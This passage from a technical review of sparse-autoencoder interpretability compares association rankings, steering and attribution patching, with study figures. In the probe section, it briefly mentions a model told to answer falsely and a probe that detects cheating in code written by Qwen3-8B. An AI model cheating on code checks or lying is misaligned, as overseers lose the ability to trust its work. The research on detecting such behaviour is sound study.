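If a behaviour occurs exactly when the parent feature is on, the firing rates give the parent's latent a correlation of 0.87 with the behaviour, so it will rank near the top, while the child's latent has a correlation of 0.40. A language model may have hundreds of children for one parent, such as all the words that start with S. A latent that absorbs 1 per cent of this parent's cases has a correlation of only 0.09, yet it fully represents the parent feature in those cases. A researcher who ablates the top latent would find that the behaviour persists on an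 odd mix of inputs.

Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest.

Hedging has the opposite relation to width. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent. In their simplest example, an SAE with a single latent has to represent two features, and the second is on only when the first is, in a fifth of those cases. The latent pointed mostly along the first feature, but its cosine similarity to the second was about a quarter as large, when ideally it would have ignored the second. This mixture reduces the average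 reconstruction error. If a behaviour depended on the second feature alone, the latent's correlation with that behaviour would be about 0.5, compared with 1 for a dedicated latent, and ablating the latent would mostly remove the first feature.

One test of hedging in real models is to add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training, and check whether the old latents lose a component along the new directions. The old latents did lose one at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the loss was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. Narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore makes hedging worse. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption but also make hedging worse.

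Allowing too few latents to fire also causes mixing, even in a dictionary with a latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active latents mixed correlated features in every latent, yet had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features under the same limit (4.88). Training for good reconstruction therefore moves the SAE away from the true features. In the paper's tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, latents were most useful for classification with around 200 active per token, while many published SAEs allow fewer than 100.

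### Latents that track grammar without controlling it

Even a latent that closely tracks a known property may have no effect on the output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a small fragment of English. The rules that generate a language determine which properties a model has to track. In the arithmetic language, each operator comes before its operands, so a model must count how many expressions are still needed. The models produced valid strings more than 99 per cent of the time.

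The SAEs contained latents whose activations correlated with such properties at 0.81 to 0.999. One latent, with a correlation of 0.972, fired when exactly one more expression was needed. Menon and colleagues fixed it at zero, at its maximum and at minus its maximum while the model completed four unfinished sequences, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model generated the right number every time. In the English fragment, changing the latent for adjectives, which had a correlation of 0.985, had essentially no visible effect on the mix of word types or on grammaticality. Changing the latents for other parts of speech gave the same result.

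These latents are false alarms, but they also suggest that correlation missed something. The arithmetic model still used the count, so it must have represented the count either outside the latent that correlation picked out or both there and elsewhere. Duplication is especially plausible in the English case, where the SAE let 128 latents fire at once to describe an activation with only 128 dimensions. It is less plausible for the arithmetic latent, which came from an SAE with 16 active at a time. Menon and colleagues examined a handful of latents that they could interpret, so their results do not show how common such errors are.

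They also tried to fix the problem by adding a loss term. It takes a weighted average of the latents of two similar tokens and penalises the SAE if the model's output is not the same weighted average of the two original outputs. The new SAEs had latents with the expected effects for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Raising the adjective latents, for example, made nouns more likely, although the text quickly became ungrammatical. But the method found no interpretable latents in the bracket and arithmetic models. The loss rewards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear, so it favours the features that a linear method already handles best. In English, which words may follow an adjective does not depend on the rest of the sentence, whereas counting requires attention to earlier tokens.

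### Varying the correlation between known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and generated about 383,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on versions of this dataset in which two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, were correlated to different degrees. They therefore knew the content of the sentences in advance, but not the features the models use.

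For most methods, including supervised probes, learned features began to match concepts less well once the correlation between concepts passed about 0.5. Each concept was spread over many latents, although each latent tended to respond to only one concept. Adding latents to a probe kept improving it substantially until it had at least 10, so a cut-off that keeps one or two latents per concept would discard most of the relevant ones.

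They then steered with the latent that had the highest gradient score for each concept and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, SAE type and correlation level, the intended change averaged at most a third of the sum of the unintended changes. The unintended changes were spread over seven to nine other concept values, so a typical one was roughly half the size of the intended one, and the correlations had not indicated side effects this large.

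When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, though, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93 to 1.00, even for SAEs trained on strongly correlated concepts. This is evidence against the idea that interactions are everywhere. However, they paired latents for unrelated concepts, such as tense and subject area, so there was little reason to expect one to gate the other.

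## Association rankings compared with interventions in language models

In full-sized language models, researchers check an association ranking against a second measure of importance, usually the effect of an intervention. Few studies also test latents that the ranking left out, so most can count the ranking's false alarms but not the important latents it missed.

### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

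Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct short factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. They told it to answer incorrectly and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". They used an existing truth probe, a direction w at layer 20. The probe separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it has a 98% chance of scoring a random true statement above a random false one.

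They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by probe alignment, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by gradient sensitivity, the average absolute slope of m = logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to each latent. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

| Length of each list | Latents on both lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
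| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

The overlap was far above chance but only 11 to 14 per cent of either list. Over the whole dictionary, the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.10, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

They then ablated groups of latents. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing the same number of latents that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and removing random latents flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's own reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. When the rankings came from one half of the statements and the ablations from the other, the gap between shared and probe-only latents narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent.

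A comparison of five sets of 16 latents is more informative about what went wrong:

| Set of 16 latents | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe-alignment list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

To build the first set, they gave each latent a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1 and fitted the weights so that Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ(w·dᵢ) matched the probe's output, with a penalty on the total weight. The fit used neither gradients nor the model's answers. Only 3 of the set's 16 latents were also in the probe-alignment top 16, yet ablating the set had nearly the same effect as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1 per cent. The probe therefore contained the information needed to find effective latents, but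 the alignment ranking missed most of them because it ignores how strongly each latent fires. The latent for "short" was missed in the first-letter probe for the same reason.

The 12 per cent overlap shows that two weak rankings disagree, not that the probe missed 88 per cent of the latents that the model uses. By the chain rule, the slope of m with respect to latent i is g·dᵢ, where g is the slope of m with respect to the whole activation vector. Both rankings therefore measure how closely a latent's direction lines up with another direction, w for the probe and g for the gradient, and neither accounts for the latent's activation. The top gradient latents also flipped slightly fewer answers than the top probe latents. Multiplying the slope by the activation, as attribution patching does, would have given a fairer reference.

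The model was also told to lie, and it followed the instruction poorly. It answered correctly on 40 per cent of statements, when perfect obedience would have given zero. In a sample of 800, it answered "True" 710 times. Of the 90 answers that flipped in that sample, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell to 33 per cent. The shared latents seem to control a tendency to answer "True", and Tiwari and colleagues do not claim to have found a general mechanism for deception. The effect varied by subject, from 24 per cent of Spanish translations to none of the statements in two of the twelve categories. These results all come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

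Three further results affect how to run such a comparison:

- Ablating more latents did not always have more effect. Flips peaked at 31 per cent with 96 shared latents and fell to 10 per cent with all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answers the other way. Someone who ablated only the full set would have judged it weaker than its first 16 members.
- The list of latents that a probe relies on can depend on a training setting. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted the probe by logistic regression, with different penalties on large weights. Accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or above, but under the strongest penalty only about 4 of the top 30 latents matched those of the unpenalised probe.
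- The SAE may not contain what the probe reads. For a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, 74 per cent of the probe's signal lay in the SAE's reconstruction error. Ablating 50 latents flipped 33 per cent of the probe's predictions when it read the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2 per cent when it read the model's actual activations.

Removing the truth direction changed many answers, so that probe had at least found a direction the model uses, but some other probes have not. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in each model's training. The probes read their target almost perfectly from the first checkpoint onwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding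 random directions of the same length. In four cases early in training it made the answers worse, and in one case it improved them.

Some of these null results are unsurprising, because models early in training could not yet do the tasks and so had no behaviour to steer. But the 12-billion-parameter model learned to express the answer by the end of training, and steering still had no detectable effect. Xun's findings are compatible with those of Tiwari and colleagues, because Xun tested whether adding a direction shifts the answer, while Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the direction.

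### Latents that follow the input and latents that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* defines two scores that separate what activates a latent from the latent's effect on the output. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent's direction, dᵢ, should promote most. Multiplying dᵢ, after a normalisation step, by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last vector into token scores gives each token a score, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens are used.

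The input score uses up to 100 texts on which the latent fires strongly. It is the share of these texts in which the token with the highest activation is one of the 20 tokens.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the latent. Let p be the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest, r that token's rank, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

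P = (1 − r/V) · p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(ordinary)

One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength gave a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

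They scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. Latents in early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, those in late layers had the reverse, and those in middle layers scored low on both. Most latents had at least one score near zero, and only a few scored high on both. About 60 per cent had an output score below 0.01.

The input score is too narrow to show that latents found by association rarely affect the output. A latent scores above zero only if it fires on the same tokens that it promotes. One that fires on "San" and promotes "Francisco" would score zero, even though it has a regular trigger and would correlate strongly with the next word. The output score is also narrow, because it is measured on one neutral prompt and covers only particular tokens. A latent can score low on both if it acts only in certain contexts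 or by changing what later layers compute, which may be why both scores are low in the middle layers.

Filtering latents by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text from 0 to 2. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average for Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain in the paper's abstract comes from comparing these results with lower scores that AxBench's creators had published for SAEs. The higher averages cover only concepts whose latents passed the filter.

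Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use a criterion that doesn't require a latent to promote particular tokens. They amplify one latent and measure how the model's confidence in its next token changes:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pⱼ

ΔC = C(amplified) − C(ordinary)

They take the sum over the k most likely tokens and select the latents with the largest ΔC in either direction. In tests on three models, the average steering score was 0.13 to 0.17 with no selection, 0.23 to 0.29 with selection by output score and 0.29 to 0.40 with selection by ΔC. Selecting by ΔC was 13 to 41 per cent better than selecting by output score, depending on the model. But part of the gain may come from the procedure, because they divided the ranked latents into tiers, tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best for each SAE.

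The study also tested whether SAEs with easily described latents are better for steering. Its interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict where it fires. Across 90 SAEs, this score was a poor guide to steering. Its rank correlation was 0.30 with the steering score and −0.07 with the gain from selecting latents by ΔC.

Both criteria measure a latent's effect with a single pair of model runs. Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, a method from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removes the same latent in many contexts and records the effect in each. Removal causes a change δ(c) in context c, and the corresponding change in token scores is Δ(c) = W_U·δ(c), where W_U is the model's output matrix. The method analyzes the shape of the cloud these effects form. If the effects all point the same way, the latent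 acts as a single, consistent steering direction. The cloud can also lie along one axis, split into several groups for different contexts, occupy a few dimensions, or have no clear shape.

One would expect the sign-changing feature described earlier, whose effects can cancel out on average, to have the shape of an axis. But the method describes latents that some other rule has already selected, in a sample of contexts, so it would help to recognise such a latent only if that rule had selected it.

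### Correlating first and intervening second

*CorrSteer* is the best case for correlation because it uses correlation only to pick candidate latents. In each layer, it selects the latent whose activation on generated tokens correlates most positively with a correct answer, and it sets the steering strength to that latent's average activation on correct answers. A stricter version of the method then tests these latents on validation data and keeps only those that improve on the unsteered model.

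The number of latents that pass the test depends heavily on the task. On Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 latents passed for refusing harmful requests, and 24 passed for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. 17 and 14 passed for two sets of questions about social bias, and only 5 passed for a harder version of MMLU. On Gemma-2-2B, 7 of 25 passed for bias questions. A latent that fails may still affect the behaviour, since the test measures only whether amplifying it improves the score.

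Before any pruning, steering with the top-correlated latent in every layer raised Gemma-2-2B's exam accuracy from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent and its refusal of harmful requests from 47 to 74 per cent. Latents chosen by mutual information did about as well on the exam (55.0 per cent) and better on one set of bias questions (64.8 against 62.1 per cent). When Cho and colleagues steered with random latents as a control, exam accuracy fell to 6.3 per cent. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so random steering must have broken the model's ability to answer, although they call the result comparable to chance. The control shows that selecting by correlation avoids latents that damage performance, but not that it finds the important ones.

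The intervention also misses the same kinds of features as the ranking. Steering adds the same vector to every response, so a latent passes only if pushing it in one direction helps on average. A feature whose effect changes sign between prompts would fail both stages, as would one that helps only alongside another latent. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, steering with one latent per layer lowered average accuracy from 54 to 40 per cent, with very large differences between runs. Cho and colleagues attribute this to reasoning problems needing different steering at different steps. In one run at normal strength, steering for refusal also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2 to 22 per cent.

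They discard latents that correlate negatively with success, because subtracting their directions never helped much and sometimes did great harm. On one set of bias questions, subtracting one such latent per layer cut accuracy from 75 to 12 per cent. This doesn't show that those latents are unimportant, because subtracting a fixed vector changes the activations even where the latent is inactive, which ablation would not do.

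The method tests 31 latents out of about a million in the Llama dictionaries, so its pass rates can show false alarms but not misses. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It took the 300 latents with the highest contrast in firing frequency between safety-related prompts and neutral text, then discarded any that shifted the model's output by less than a small threshold. All 300 passed on Llama-3.1-8B, 113 on Qwen3-8B and 75 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Five other Gemma-2 settings kept exactly 100 each, which suggests a cap on the number kept.

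For comparison, about 40 per cent of the random latents in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* had an output score above 0.01. The two tests aren't identical and cover different layers, but a pass rate of 25 per cent at layer 20 is no evidence that the contrast score had found latents with unusually strong effects. The second filter was useful, though, because 73 of the 75 latents that passed raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points at some steering strength. At layer 36, only 54 of 100 did so within the range tested.

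### Whether the highest-ranked latents steer best

Liu and colleagues tested rankings from four association scores by varying the number of top latents used for steering from 100 to 1,500. Steering success generally rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell, so latents further down the rankings added little or reduced success.

Some partly random sets steered better than the original top 100, but this is weak evidence against the ranking. There were 32 such sets, and success rates typically vary by about a point from run to run, so some would probably have scored higher than the top 100 even if all the sets were equally good.

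A later comparison in the same paper is more useful. On the task of making Gemma-2-2B's text less toxic, these were the success rates, averaged here over the four scores:

| Latents used for steering | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Top k | 68.6% |
| Core latents from the ranking, plus random ones from an extended list | 66.4% |
| Core latents from the ranking, plus their nearest neighbours from the extended list | 69.9% |
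| Ten times as many top latents | 66.5% |

Filling the places by rank is therefore better than filling them at random, but adding neighbours (latents with similar directions) is slightly better still. In the main experiments, which covered two models, three tasks and four scores, adding neighbours improved the results in all 24 combinations, by 1.4 percentage points on average.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents. These latents steer equally well, but some get high association scores and others get low ones. The lists also appeared to include false positives. Two of the top five latents for toxicity by difference of means were described as relating to perspectives in relationships and to medical test results. Their method draws neighbours from a longer version of the same ranking, so it can't recover a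 latent with no association of its own.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied prompts containing a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and tried to make the model answer from the passage. They first selected latents by mutual information, often more than 50 in a layer, and then tested each one by steering with it alone on 200 examples.

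In layer 30 of Gemma-2-9B, the most useful latent ranked relatively low in the selection, below some weak ones, so a shorter list would have missed it. Steering with some single latents also worked better than steering with the whole selection. Zhang and colleagues then built a set of only 8 latents for this model that outperformed each of its members. However, the one-at-a-time test included only latents that had passed the mutual-information cut-off, so it shows errors in the list's order but can't measure how many useful latents the list left out.

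### When the reference ranking is distorted

Interventions can also produce misleading rankings. Many language models have massive activations, very large values in a few dimensions that help control where attention goes. These can concentrate nearly all the activation variance along one direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that this direction can dominate a ranking by ablation.

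One study trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much zeroing each one worsened the language model's predictions. It then looked for each top latent in another SAE, counting a match if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

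This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. It can use one latent that points straight along it, or dozens that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, with the unwanted parts cancelling out. Each training run produces a different combination. Zeroing one latent in such a group breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the latent looks important. Delisle and Tan reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage by removing only the part of a top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. These latents were about 1 per cent of the dictionary, but they filled the top of the list.

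The simplest repair, which needs no retraining, is to exclude every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removed between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent of latents. Afterwards, 77.5 to 96 per cent of the top 50 latents had a match in another run.

To test whether the new ranking was also more useful, they chose five latents from each top 50 and patched them to switch a sentence's verb between "is" and "are". To count as a success, the latents also had to show no reaction when only a different noun changed. The success rate rose from zero with the original ranking to 9 per cent on GPT-2, 32 per cent on Pythia-1.4B and 4 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B with the new one. By this test, the original ranking, which was based on ablation, had left usable latents out of its top 50.

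The problem varies by model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the dominant direction holds 70 to 78 per cent of the variance, and 87 to 92 per cent of the top latents recurred without any correction. Most of the comparisons above used Gemma-2, so this distortion probably doesn't explain their results. It also seems to matter less for association scores. When Delisle and Tan picked 20 latents by mutual information for text classification, removing the dominant direction before training the SAE changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

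### The studies side by side

The table gives the share of reference latents that a ranking missed and the share of ranked latents that failed the test. A dash means the experiment could not measure that share.

| Study | Ranking and cut-off | Reference test | Share missed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | Probe alignment, top 16 | Top 16 by gradient | 88% | – |
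| Tiwari and colleagues | Probe alignment, top 16 | The 16 latents chosen by probe weight and activation | 81% | – |
| Cho and colleagues | Correlation, top latent per layer | Improvement when steered | – | 13–84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Firing-frequency contrast, top 300 | Shift in the output when amplified | – | 0–75% |
| Liu and colleagues | Four association scores, top 100 | Steering with partly random sets | Some, not counted | – |
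| Zhang and colleagues | Mutual information, variable cut-off | Steering one at a time | – | Most were weak |
| Delisle and Tan | Ablation effect, top 50 | Match in another SAE (five worst models) | – | 87–96% |

Averaging these shares would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. The two figures for missed latents concern the same list of 16 and differ only because they use different references. Neither reference lists every latent that affects the answers. Overlap also depends on the length of the lists, and it reaches 100 per cent when both include the whole dictionary.

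The failure rates have different denominators and standards of success. A latent can fail in *CorrSteer* because it makes answers worse, which is still a real effect, whereas Delisle and Tan count a latent as a failure when a second SAE has no similar direction. The failure rates also cannot be converted into miss rates, because the tests covered only latents that the rankings had selected.

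## How accurate gradient estimates of a feature's effect are

Most of the comparisons above tested only a short list of latents, because each exact test takes a forward pass. A gradient score estimates the effect of every latent in the dictionary at once, so it could find effects that an association ranking misses. But it only approximates the effect of an intervention, and it can be zero for a latent with a large effect.

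### Attribution patching on a pair of prompts

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates it with two prompts that differ in one word. In the first, John and Mary go to the store and John gives the bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so it should be "John". The output measure m is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To estimate the effect of copying an activation a from the first run into the second, a researcher takes the slope from a backward pass on the second prompt:

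estimated effect = (a₁ − a₂) · ∂m/∂a, with the slope taken at a₂

If the activation is a vector, the researcher multiplies the change in each entry by the gradient for that entry and adds up the results. Nanda calculates that patching every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much computation as estimating the effects from gradients. Within a layer, the estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members, so the method misses effects that depend on other components.

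### A feature behind a threshold

Suppose that a feature f affects the output only when it exceeds 1:

m = ReLU(f − 1)

Moving the feature f from 0 to 2 raises the output m from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. The slope at f = 0 is 0, so the gradient estimate is 2 × 0 = 0. For the move from 2 back to 0, the slope at f = 2 is 1, so the estimate is −2, twice the true effect of −1. A researcher would therefore miss this feature with the slope from the f = 0 prompt and overrate it with the slope from the f = 2 prompt.

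Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the starting point (the baseline), x is the end point, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second half, so the average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the true effect. With a single variable this always works, because integrating a slope gives the total change. With several variables, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

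Sundararajan and colleagues use the mirror image of this example. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Its slope at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output by 1.

Averaging the slope over several points for each latent separately loses most of the speed advantage of gradients. A faster version, EAP-IG, changes all the latents together. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it, the method gradually blends one prompt's input embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) into the other's and averages the slopes along the way.

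Moving everything together measures something different, though, and can produce new misses. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path, it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none, even though setting x₂ back to 0 at the end point would reduce the output to 0.

### AtP* and two further causes of misses

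Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, made the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with exact patching, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They focused on real effects that attribution patching misses. One cause was flat regions like the one in the ReLU example. The problem is worst in attention, where the softmax flattens out.

In an attention head, each position computes a query vector, and each position it can attend to supplies a key vector. Each query and key pair gives a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 7, on a scale where 0 gives a weight of one half. The weight is then 0.999 and the slope is only 0.0009. A patch that lowers the score to −7 cuts the weight to 0.001, but the linear estimate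 of the change is −14 × 0.0009, or about −0.013, which is only about 1 per cent of the true change.

AtP*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, computes this step exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query, it combines the query from the other prompt with the keys from the current one, runs the softmax, and compares the new weights Aₖ′ with the old weights Aₖ:

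estimated effect = Σₖ (Aₖ′ − Aₖ) · ∂m/∂Aₖ

For a key, the method does the same for every query that can attend to it and sums the results. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On a prompt pair about which country a city is in, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. It applies only to the queries and keys themselves, so the estimate for an earlier latent that changes a query still depends on the slope of the softmax.

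The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also indirectly, by changing what later layers do, and these effects can partly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true total.

AtP* counters such cancellations with a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by L − 1. In the example, if the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through just one later layer, the estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.10, which equals the true effect only by coincidence. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons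 that GradDrop raised from very low ranks. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which fits cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The effects that cancel tend to differ between prompts, so GradDrop helps less when the estimates are averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates, which also prevents a feature's positive and negative effects on different prompts from cancelling out in the average.

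After both repairs, only a small minority of the important components were still missed. To estimate how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 top-ranked components and patched random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of subsets that contained it with that of subsets that did not. If effects roughly add up, this comparison gives an upper limit at a chosen confidence level. They did not test any of this on SAE latents.

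### Measuring the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a formula for the error. Let δ be the change in an activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of m, which describes how the slope itself changes. Then

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is half the curvature along the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L₃|δ|³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the curvature changes. The estimate grows in proportion to δ, while the leading error grows with its square, so halving δ halves the relative error.

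Their median errors mostly follow this pattern:

| What was patched | Models tested | Error of the plain estimate | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 4 | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| One neuron, after its activation function | 2 | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| One neuron, before its activation function | 3 | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| A whole MLP layer's output | 1 | 46% | 16% |
| The whole residual stream | 2 | 42–45% | 14% |

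Nanda had seen a similar contrast in GPT-2 Small, where gradient estimates were good for head outputs but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. One reason is the normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A small addition to the stream hardly changes the divisor, but replacing the whole vector can change it a lot.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the layers downstream of the patch. In three model families, the curvature of the whole path from a neuron to the output was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates gave errors above 750 per cent.

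The activation function's local curvature still seems to matter for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35 per cent for patches before the activation function but 4 per cent for patches after it, although the downstream layers were the same. The measure of local curvature also ignores how strongly the neuron affects the output, which would weaken the correlation in any case. This is encouraging for SAE latents, because a latent's activation is already the value after the encoder's threshold, so patching it does not cross that threshold.

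### Screen, flag and fix

The correction adds the missing term, ½δᵀHδ, to the estimate. Calculating it takes one more backward pass per component, which differentiates the gradient without writing out the huge matrix H. A single pass for all components together takes much less compute, but each component's result also includes the effects of moving the others.

Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with the plain estimate, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only those. Despite its name, a high score means an unreliable estimate:

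R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimate|)

The estimate is sound when R is near 0, but its error may be as large as the estimate itself when R is near 1. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of components and caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Since R contains the correction term, anyone who has computed R for every component already has the simple correction. Flagging saves work when the flagged components are then treated with a method that needs more computation, such as a correction in several steps or exact patching.

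On the task with the two names, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small had the 7th largest true effect of 144 heads, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a list of the top 20 would have left it out. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Such misses were much more common on some tasks than on others. Comparing the five heads with the largest estimates with the five that had the largest true effects gives these shares:

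| Task | Models tested | True top five heads missed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 4 | 12–22% |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 2 | 26–31% |
| Recalling a fact | 3 | 53–69% |

A median error of 4 to 7 per cent for heads therefore doesn't show that a ranking is accurate, because a ranking depends on the largest effects, and those had much larger errors. Zhang and Wang found that the error on the five most important heads was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task.

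The correction did not always help. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot, raising the error from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18 per cent. On factual prompts in the same model, five steps reduced the error only from 69 to 64 per cent. Integrated gradients with ten points per head, which should come close to the true effect, also had an error of 64 per cent, so something other than curvature probably contributes. Integrated gradients was also too slow for larger models. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

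The correction also fails on the ReLU example. At f = 0 the output has no slope and no curvature, so the correction leaves the estimate at zero. The theory assumes a smooth function, but ReLU has a sharp corner. Real models often use smooth activation functions, but these are also almost flat far below the threshold. Zhang and Wang flag every component whose estimate is exactly zero, but a single correction step would leave this component's estimate at zero. Five steps would give an estimate of 0.8, because two of the five would start beyond the threshold.

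### Single latents are easier

Zhang and Wang also tested SAE latents, and the plain estimates were almost perfect. They used SAEs with 24,576 latents on the residual stream at two layers of GPT-2 Small, and 50 prompts from the names task. They kept every latent whose true effect was larger than 0.00000001.

| Layer | Latents compared | Correlation with true effects | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
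| 5 | 2,476 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |
| 9 | 2,500 | 0.9996 | 0.00067 |

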